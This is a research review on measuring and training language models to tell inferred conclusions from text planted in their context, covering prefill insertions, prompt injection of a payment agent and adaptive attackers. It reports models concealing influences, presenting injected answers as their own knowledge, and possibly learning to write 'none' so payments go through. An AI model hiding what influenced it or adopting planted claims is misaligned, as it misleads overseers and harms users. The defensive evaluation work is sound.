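
Labels provide even less information about the agent's own inferences. Under the least-trusted-source rule, a conclusion from two reliable documents is treated as reliable even if the agent combined them badly, while a sound conclusion from five unreliable pages is treated as unreliable. The software can record that the agent based "this account is safe to pay" on the supplier database and an invoice, but someone still has to check whether the conclusion follows.

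## Measuring the ability

Software labels don't show whether an agent reached a conclusion soundly, or reached it at all. A company might therefore ask the agent that makes its payments whether it inferred that the new account was safe or read that somewhere. Correct answers about conclusions planted in its context could come from habit rather than skill, since an agent that always replies "I read it" would get them all right.

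### Separating skill from habit

Suppose researchers ask a model about 300 conclusions. It inferred 100 of them, it read another 100 in documents, and the last 100 never came up during the run. These are invented answers:

| Actual origin | "I inferred it" | "I read it" | "It never came up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 51 | 33 | 16 |
| Read | 11 | 73 | 16 |
| Never came up | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The model seems better at recognising conclusions it read (73%) than conclusions it inferred (51%). But when it mistakes a new conclusion for one that came up earlier, it answers "I read it" three times as often as "I inferred it", so the difference could come from a habit of answering "I read it".

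Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each conclusion gives the model some amount of evidence that the conclusion is its own, and that the model answers "I inferred it" when this evidence passes a threshold. Its measure of sensitivity is $d'$, the score from the word-pair tests. The criterion, $c$, measures where the threshold lies:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

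$H$ and $F$ are now the shares of inferred and read conclusions that the model claims as its own, and $z$ is the same bell-curve conversion as in those tests. Excluding the "never came up" answers, $H$ is 51 out of 84 and $F$ is 11 out of 84, so $d'$ is 1.39 and $c$ is 0.43. The positive $c$ means the model is biased against claiming conclusions as its own. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would get about 76% of each kind right.

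These formulas fail when a share is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual correction adds half an answer to the count and one to the total, but this can't restore missing information. When Ranjan and colleagues asked about each word immediately, every model recognised all the words it had made up. $H$ was therefore the same for every model, and $d'$ varied only with how often they claimed supplied words as their own. Gemma 3 12B had a negative $d'$ of −0.95 after feedback in the shorter runs, so it could partly separate the sources but reversed the labels. Averaging its score with positive scores from other models would hide this.

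Researchers can also remove much of the habit by showing the model two conclusions, one inferred and one read, and asking which it inferred. A general preference for "I read it" doesn't favor either conclusion, although a preference for the first option might affect the choice. Hahami and colleagues controlled for that preference in their concept-injection tests by running every comparison twice, with the stronger injection in a different sentence each time. Researchers could similarly swap the order of the two conclusions. A model with a $d'$ of 1.39 should then choose correctly about 84% of the time.

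A model's confidence in its source judgements should be scored separately for each source. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones, using an AUC where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the shorter runs, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's $d'$ from 2.01 to 2.28, but the AUC was only 0.34, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. This happened because its confidence differed between the two sources. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence more informative. A confidence cut-off that suits one model may also be useless for another, because the odds of a higher confidence rating differed about 40-fold between models.

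### Separating knowledge from guessing

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, took a different approach, which also uses the "never came up" answers. They treat each answer as the result of a few steps that either succeed or end in a guess. In a simple version for language models:

- The model recognises with probability $D$ that a conclusion came up in the run.
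- If it does, it also knows the source with probability $d_I$ for inferred conclusions and $d_R$ for read ones.
- If it recognises the conclusion but not the source, it guesses "I inferred it" with probability $a$ and "I read it" otherwise.
- If it doesn't recognise the conclusion, it guesses with probability $b$ that the conclusion came up, and then guesses the source in the same way.

The probabilities of claiming a conclusion are then

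$$P(\text{"inferred"} \mid \text{inferred}) = D d_I + D(1-d_I)a + (1-D)ba$$

$$P(\text{"inferred"} \mid \text{read}) = D(1-d_R)a + (1-D)ba$$

$$P(\text{"inferred"} \mid \text{new}) = ba$$

For the answer "It never came up", the probability is $1-b$ if the conclusion is new and $(1-D)(1-b)$ if it isn't.

The last row of the table gives the guessing rates. The model labeled 20 of the 100 new conclusions as having come up, so $b = 0.2$, and it attributed 5 of those 20 to its own inference, so $a = 0.25$. The 16 missed conclusions in each of the other rows give $D = 0.8$. Solving the first two equations gives $d_I = d_R = 0.5$. The model identifies the source without guessing equally often for both kinds of conclusion, and the gap between 73% and 51% comes entirely from its tendency to guess "I read it".

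This version assumes that the model recognises both kinds of conclusion equally well and always guesses sources in the same proportion. Without such assumptions, there would be seven unknowns but only six independent numbers in the table. The choice matters because several biases can interact and distort the results, as Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argue in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*. They illustrate this with the well-known findings that people remember words better when they produce them themselves and remember pictures better than words.

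Psychologists disagree about whether people either know a source or guess, as the multinomial model assumes, or have varying amounts of evidence for it, as signal detection assumes. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) defended their multinomial model as a good approximation and questioned the standard signal detection curves for source judgements. According to Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, the dispute has also led researchers to ask whether people can remember the source of something they don't recognise. The choice of model may matter little in practice. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared a 1996 successor of the multinomial model with a signal detection model in five experiments and found the two at least equally valid for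 measuring bias.

It makes sense to report both for language models. While the documents are still in the context, $D$ should be close to 1 and the extra answer adds little. The extra answer becomes useful once a summary has replaced the documents, because a model may then fail to recognise a conclusion at all.

### When planted text is rare

Most of the alarms that even a skilled model raises can be false if planted text is rare. In the prefill tests, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.2% on inserted reasoning. It raised no false alarms, so it caught $2 \times 67.2 - 100 = 34.4\%$ of the insertions.

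A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that there will be none in use. If $n$ genuine turns produce no alarm, the highest false alarm rate $f$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05$$

The researchers kept 652 questions for Opus. If each supplied one genuine turn, $f$ could still be about 0.46%.

Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 turns and attackers insert text into one turn in 1,000. Opus would catch about 34 of the 100 insertions. At a rate of 0.46%, it would also raise about 460 false alarms in the other 99,900 turns, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of turns with planted text and $h$ is the share of those that the model catches, the share of correct alarms is

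$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)f}$$

To be confident that at least half the alarms are correct, the company would need $f$ to be below about 0.034%. Showing this would take roughly 8,700 genuine turns with no false alarms.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Making fourteen phone calls for every insertion caught may be acceptable before large payments, but stopping the agent each time would be disruptive. The actual false-alarm rate could also be much lower than 0.46%, or higher, because the genuine turns in the tests answered trivial questions about preferences, while an agent's turns are longer and more varied. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Flash labeled up to 7.9% of its genuine turns as not its own. At that rate, only about one alarm in 80 would be correct, even if the model caught every insertion.

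The example also shows why balanced accuracy can't replace $d'$. A model that reached 67.2% without favoring either answer would have a $d'$ of 0.89. Opus, which has the same balanced accuracy but hardly ever says "not me", would have a $d'$ of about 2.8 with 652 genuine turns. That figure depends heavily on the correction for zero false alarms, and would be about 2.0 with only 65 genuine turns. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the scores.

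### What else can produce a good score

Neither method can show what the model bases its answers on. A model that detects unusual punctuation could have a high $d'$ for inserted text without keeping track of any source. Researchers have to rule out such explanations when they design the test:

| Confound | How it distorts the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The model disowns text that doesn't sound like its own | Use both styles for both sources, and let the tested model imitate its own earlier answers |
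| Implausible content | The model disowns claims that it thinks are false or harmful | Use the same claims, true and false, for both sources |
| Task success | The model claims work that went well | Compare successes with successes and failures with failures |
| Formatting | Tags or hidden data reveal which text is inserted | Send all text through the same software and inspect exactly what the model receives |
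| Prompt wording | The question suggests an answer | Fix several wordings in advance, change the order of the options, and ask unrelated control questions |
| Redundancy between sources | The model had more than one sufficient source, so no single answer is right | Use invented facts, allow the answer "both", and remove all copies of a claim together |
| Exclusion of difficult items | The score covers only cases where the model behaves as expected | Report how many items were dropped, and give results with and without them |

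It is easy to overlook which cases a score excludes. The prefill researchers dropped every question on which a model's choice varied, which left 43% of the questions for Opus. This was reasonable, because nobody can tell whether a model resisted a planted preference if it had no stable one. Afendulev and colleagues likewise kept only runs with the expected answer and source report. Neither score estimates how often models are right about everything they conclude.

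A model may also get a source wrong because it misread the text. Ranjan and colleagues found that failing to copy a supplied word was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement in the immediate test. In the delayed test without feedback, models identified the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had not. A test should therefore check that the model can repeat a claim before asking where the claim came from.

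A model's failure to object to a false conclusion doesn't show whether it can identify the conclusion's source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models miss errors in their own output that they can catch in outside text, and found an average rate of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3% on average, so the models could usually find the error but didn't check for it unprompted. A test that counted every uncorrected error as a source mistake would confuse failing to check for errors with failing to identify their source.

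### A decisive test

To test whether a model can tell conclusions supplied in its context from those it inferred itself, researchers would need to compare cases where the same conclusion came from each source. They should also vary whether the conclusion is true and whether it is written in the model's style or another's. This gives eight combinations, which can all be produced with a single kind of problem.

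The researchers first write problems about invented companies, such as working out what a customer owes after discounts, part payments and currency conversions. The problems must be hard enough that the model sometimes gets them wrong. The model attempts each one many times without help, and the researchers save its correct and incorrect totals, along with the working, as the inferred conclusions. To get working in the other style, they tell the model to write it the way a different model would.

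In new runs, the researchers supply a saved total and the steps that led to it, either in the original words or as rephrased by another model. They place this text either in a document or in the model's own turn. In every run, the model then repeats the total in the same fixed sentence and does some unrelated work. Finally, it says whether it inferred the total, read it or did both, or whether the total never came up. The researchers also ask about totals that were in neither the documents nor the model's answers, to estimate how often the model guesses.

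The researchers can't simply assume that the model used the total they supplied, because it may have ignored it and done the calculation. They therefore remove the supplied text and rerun everything after it, perhaps 20 times:

$$E = P(\text{total} \mid \text{text supplied}) - P(\text{total} \mid \text{text removed})$$

If the model gives a wrong total in 90% of runs with the text and 5% without it, the text caused most of those answers. If it gives a correct total in 95% of runs with the text and 90% without it, either the text or the model's own calculation was probably enough. In such cases, it can help to change one payment in the problem and leave the total in the text as it was. The model's answer should then change only if the model calculated it. This check isn't perfect, since the mismatch may itself prompt the model to calculate. The model's report of where its answer came from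 counts as correct if it matches these results, whatever the researchers intended the run to show.

They can then estimate how much each feature affects the model's answer:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{"inferred"})}{1-P(\text{"inferred"})} = \beta_0 + \beta_O O + \beta_T T + \beta_S S$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the causal checks point to inference, $T$ is 1 if the total is true, $S$ is 1 if the working is in the model's style, and each is 0 otherwise. A model that tracks origins should have a large $\beta_O$, while one that only recognises its own style would have a large $\beta_S$ and a $\beta_O$ near zero. The researchers should also check whether $\beta_O$ stays large for each combination of $T$ and $S$, because a model might track origins only when the conclusion is true.

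A large $\beta_O$ could come from rereading the context, which is useful in practice but doesn't require an internal record. With an open-weight model, researchers can distinguish rereading from using an internal record by removing the earlier text before they ask about the source. In one version they keep the vectors stored for the repeated sentence, and in the other they recompute them from the remaining text. If the model identifies the source correctly only in the first version, it must be using a trace in those vectors. If it does equally well in the second, something in the remaining text must reveal the source.

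Existing studies cover parts of this design:

| Conclusion | In the model's style | In another style |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied, true | Prefill tests, but with preferences instead of facts | Afendulev and colleagues (short facts); correct hints |
| Supplied, false | Forged reasoning, but without source reports | Afendulev and colleagues (short facts); wrong hints |
| Inferred, true | Khullar and colleagues (working code), but without source reports | Empty |
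| Inferred, false | Khullar and colleagues (failing code), but without source reports | Empty |

The hint tests come closest to measuring this ability for supplied conclusions, but they mostly measure whether the model mentions the hint unprompted. Afendulev and colleagues asked for the source, but did not include "inferred" as a possible answer. Ranjan and colleagues compared supplied content with the model's own, but used single words that were neither true nor false.

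The two empty cells matter most for telling inference from style, because without results for them, a model that claims everything written in its own style would appear to recognise its own inferences. The comparison across each row is also missing. No study in the table has a model infer a conclusion in one run and read the same conclusion in another, then asks it which happened and checks its answer against the actual cause.

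## Training the ability

Researchers have trained models on several parts of this ability. The most relevant studies teach a model to report whether something in its context changed its answer. Others teach it to label how documents support a sentence, to recognize inserted text as not its own, or to detect altered activations. The trained models usually score much higher, but it is often unclear whether they have learned to track sources or found an easier way to give the right answer.

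### Predicting what changed an answer

Rerunning a model with a piece of text removed also provides training labels without human judgement. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint such as "Hint: A". They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. Before training, the model predicted a change 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half the cases. Training raised its macro-F1 from 0.44 to 0.87 on predicting whether the answer would change.

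When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, it reached only 0.71. They conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But Qwen may instead have worked out what it would answer without the hint, which Llama can't do as well because it would often answer differently. This doesn't require any memory of how the model reached its answer, but it would still be a useful skill, since an agent could recognise that it would never have entered an account number if it hadn't read a certain web page.

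Hints are a narrow test, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The researchers turned these kinds of experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour, then trained one Qwen model on about 37,000 of them and another on about 40,000.

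They then tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every case, so agreement alone could not show whether the hint had influenced the answer. When users gave their own opinion about a personal dispute, Qwen3-8B before this training always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where removing it would have changed the answer and 9% of those where it would not. With multiple-choice hints, the figures were 83% and 53%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B made almost no false claims of influence after training, but it recognised only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential hints.

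Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts, had a higher balanced accuracy than the trained model in three of these four tests. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. This contradicts Li and colleagues' result with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it appears on more varied questions only after more training. Much of what the models learn from this training could be general knowledge about which kinds of text influence models.

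Training also changes the model, so labels made beforehand may no longer describe its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, added a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term trains the model $M$ to give the correct explanation $e$ when asked question $q$ about its behaviour. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises $M$ for how far its ordinary answers $y$ to inputs $x$ have moved from those of the original model $M_0$.

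The model's behaviour still drifted a little. All the labels described the old behaviour, but on multiple-choice hints, when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better. A company may therefore be able to reuse old labels as it continues training a model, as long as the model's behaviour stays close to the original.

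Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts and found that the effects on the answer and the effects on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. The explanation evidently depends on much of the same processing as the answer. But that would also be true if the model worked out afresh what it would answer without the hint, so the result doesn't show that the model keeps a record.

### Stating the source in the answer

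A model that can predict an influence on its answer may still leave it out of its explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) tested models on questions with inserted words or opinions. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who finishes a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from kindness to taking credit. Supervised training taught models to predict which insertions changed their answers, with a correlation of over 0.66 between predicted and actual influence. The models' explanations still didn't reliably mention those insertions.

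Reinforcement learning worked better. Cheah and colleagues rewarded an explanation only if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training. But training on inserted words improved only one of the two models when the insertions were opinions, and training on inserted opinions improved neither model when the insertions were words.

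Training a model to answer questions correctly is no substitute for training this ability directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on correct answers often improved the faithfulness of explanations by less than 0.01 or made it worse.

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains a model to end each answer with a line, visible to users, that names the information it relied on or reads "none". The researchers check this line by withholding the information and seeing whether the answer changes. They correct the line if it is wrong, then fine-tune the model on its own response with the corrected line. In their main test, this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model failed to credit any of the suggestions that changed its answer. After training,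 it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning helped much less. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. Training on shuffled labels also left final-answer accuracy at 0.50, so the improvement from CREDIT didn't come from learning the format.

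A model could score 0.76–0.89 without knowing what caused its answer, by naming the suggestion as the cause whenever its answer agrees with it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested the model on only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this rule does no better than chance. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74–0.80 on these answers, depending on the set of questions, up from about 0.5. This is the best evidence so far that training can teach a model more than to notice agreement. The model may still be judging whether it would have known the answer without the suggestion, although CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer.

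Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for other kinds of information depended on what the training covered:

| Where the suggested answer appeared | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
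| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Retrieved passages were the fourth kind of information in training. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting tool output, because it learned to name either the user or no source. The paying agent would need training examples with at least web pages, emails and its own saved notes.

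### Labelling quotation and inference

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cite the source of each sentence it writes and label how the sentence relates to that source. The label is "quotation" if the sentence copies or closely paraphrases the source, "compression" if it summarises the source, and "inference" if it follows logically from the source. GPT-4o generated the labels for existing answers, and experts checked them. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,540 examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 5,256, with a reward for matching both the expected text and the expected citations.

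A citation counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label were all right. By this standard, the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong citations, rose from 32.5 to 51.2 out of 100. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 50.5. The trained model scored 92.4 when it only had to name the right documents, so most of its mistakes were in the sentence or the label.

Inference was much harder than quotation for most of the models tested, and GenProve's training didn't close the gap. A quoted sentence shares words with its source, so a model can find the source by matching them. An inferred sentence may share few words with its sources, and the model has to work out which facts support it and whether the conclusion follows. Quotations also dominate the training data, which probably contributes to the gap.

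These labels describe how two texts are related, which may differ from how the model reached its conclusion. If a model remembers a fact from training and the documents happen to imply it, "inference" is the correct label even though the model inferred nothing. The data also contain only sentences that the documents support, so the training provides no label that fits "I verified the new details".

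### Reporting what came from training

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models can describe preferences they learned from examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences, such as how much ceiling height matters when buying a flat. The examples never stated how much weight each person gave to each feature. When asked for these weights, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights its own choices implied. Training it to report the weights for half of these people raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The training also improved its reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into it.

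The model made its choices in separate conversations, so it couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading its choices. This is good evidence that models can learn to report stored tendencies more accurately. But a stored tendency applies to many decisions, whereas the origin of a planted conclusion depends on what happened in one run.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name the training dataset behind a response when a developer adds a special marker to the prompt. The models chose correctly among five datasets about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, so the task may require only recognising each dataset's subject and style.

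### Detecting altered activations and inserted text

*Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the concept-injection test. Half the training examples had a concept vector added to the last token of the prompt, and the model learned to report an injected thought and name it. The other half had no injection, and the model learned to report no injected thought. The training used 40 concepts, four injection strengths and five wordings of the question.

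On 20 new concepts, DeepSeek-7B detected and named 85% at the weakest of the four injection strengths, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best untrained model in Lindsey's experiments. This comparison is rough because the two studies injected the vectors differently. DeepSeek-7B's success rate fell to 55% at the strongest setting, where it often repeated itself, and averaged 70% across the four strengths. It raised no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection, but its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be nearly 5%. These trials also had little variety, since the assigned concept makes no difference when nothing is injected.

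Macar and colleagues got a similar improvement by training a single bias vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 55 points, with no increase in false alarms. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't indicate whether one is present. Adding it must therefore improve the model's use of information it already had, as removing the refusal direction did.

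Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Macar and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 32B on 5,000 pairs of better and worse chat answers. Afterwards, it reported an injection 14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When they trained it only on the better answers, it reported an injection 13.5 points more often when there wasn't one than when there was. Learning to contrast two answers seems to matter, although Fonseca Rivera's result shows supervised training can work when the examples are about injections.

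Neither study tested whether the training helps a model tell an altered activation from a misleading document. A model that has learned to report any unusually prominent concept as an injected thought might do worse on that test.

Training on inserted text has had a more worrying result. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to claim their ordinary replies as intended and disown replies with a forced opening. All three training methods improved this distinction in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary replies. The improvement didn't carry over when models were asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply. For example, the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's answers to that question for ordinary and forced replies shrank from 12.7 percentage points to between 0 and 5.3.

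The same training made most models more likely to continue harmful text after a forced opening. The largest increase in the attack's success rate was 28.6 points, in Gemma 3 27B. Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a model uses the same weights to judge a forced opening and to continue it. Rewarding only the judgement can therefore still change how the model continues.

### What a model could learn instead

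Training can improve a score without improving the ability, just as feedback in the word-pair tests mostly changed which answer models preferred. The shortcut a model is likely to learn depends on where its training labels come from:

| Source of the labels | What the model could learn instead |
|---|---|
| Known insertions | To disown text that is harmful, in an unusual style or in a typical position |
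| Removal tests | To name a source whenever its answer agrees with it, or whenever the question is hard |
| Attribution scores | To name the passage that shares the most words with its answer |
| State of the key-value cache | To report that a relevant document was available |

Researchers can easily insert text themselves and be certain of its labels. But the labels show only who wrote the text, which doesn't help when an agent repeats a false claim in its own words.

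A model trained on attribution scores would also learn the scoring method's mistakes. For example, the method can give near-zero scores to copies of the same notice.

Labeling examples from the model's cached vectors would take little computing, since the model produces those vectors anyway. But the vectors may not record which source the model used, so the labels could be wrong. Training could also alter the vectors until they matched the model's report of its source. Taking the labels from a separate, unchanged copy of the model would prevent this, but the copy might reach its answer differently from the model being trained.

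Removal tests seem the best choice because they measure what affected the model's behaviour. They are harder to apply to an agent, since researchers have to rerun every step after the removed text. They also need examples of inference, which could come from the invented-company problems proposed for measuring the ability.

### Whether better reports make models safer

CREDIT made Qwen3-8B much better at reporting a user's influence but no better at resisting it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% afterwards. A payment agent trained this way might still send the money and then report that it had relied on a web page.

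Such a statement protects the company only if something acts on it. Software could require the agent to name its source before each payment and block the payment if the source is a web page. Reading the statement might also help the agent avoid errors in later steps, since attaching a correct verdict to a summary prevented nearly all the errors in LaunderBench. CREDIT's line comes after the answer, so it can't affect that answer.

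A wrong statement could also do harm. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a trained model failed to name an influence, and in 32 of them it presented the answer as its own knowledge. A finance clerk who read such a claim would probably trust the account number more. For important decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend also rerunning the model without each source. They warn that the labels used to teach disclosure could teach a model to hide its influences. A company could cause a similar problem by accident if it rewarded its agent for completing payments, because the agent might learn that more payments go through when it writes "none".

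### Attackers who adapt

The tests of CREDIT used fixed templates and existing passages, so they don't show how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it. When Zhou and colleagues merely paraphrased the templates for question metadata, the gain in Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

An attacker could also choose the kind of source the model is least likely to name. When a prompt contained both another AI's answer and conflicting metadata, the trained Qwen models named the other AI in only 8–9% of the cases where it had influenced them. Repeated attempts would help the attacker too. If a model fails to report 14% of the claims that influence it, and these failures are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of ten such claims goes unreported.

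A proper test would let an attacker see what the model says about the sources of its conclusions and keep rewriting a false claim until the model adopts it and reports no outside source for it. Researchers could then add the successful attacks to the training data and repeat the test with new attackers. If the model has learned to track what influenced it, attackers should need more attempts each round, including when they use kinds of sources that the training didn't cover.
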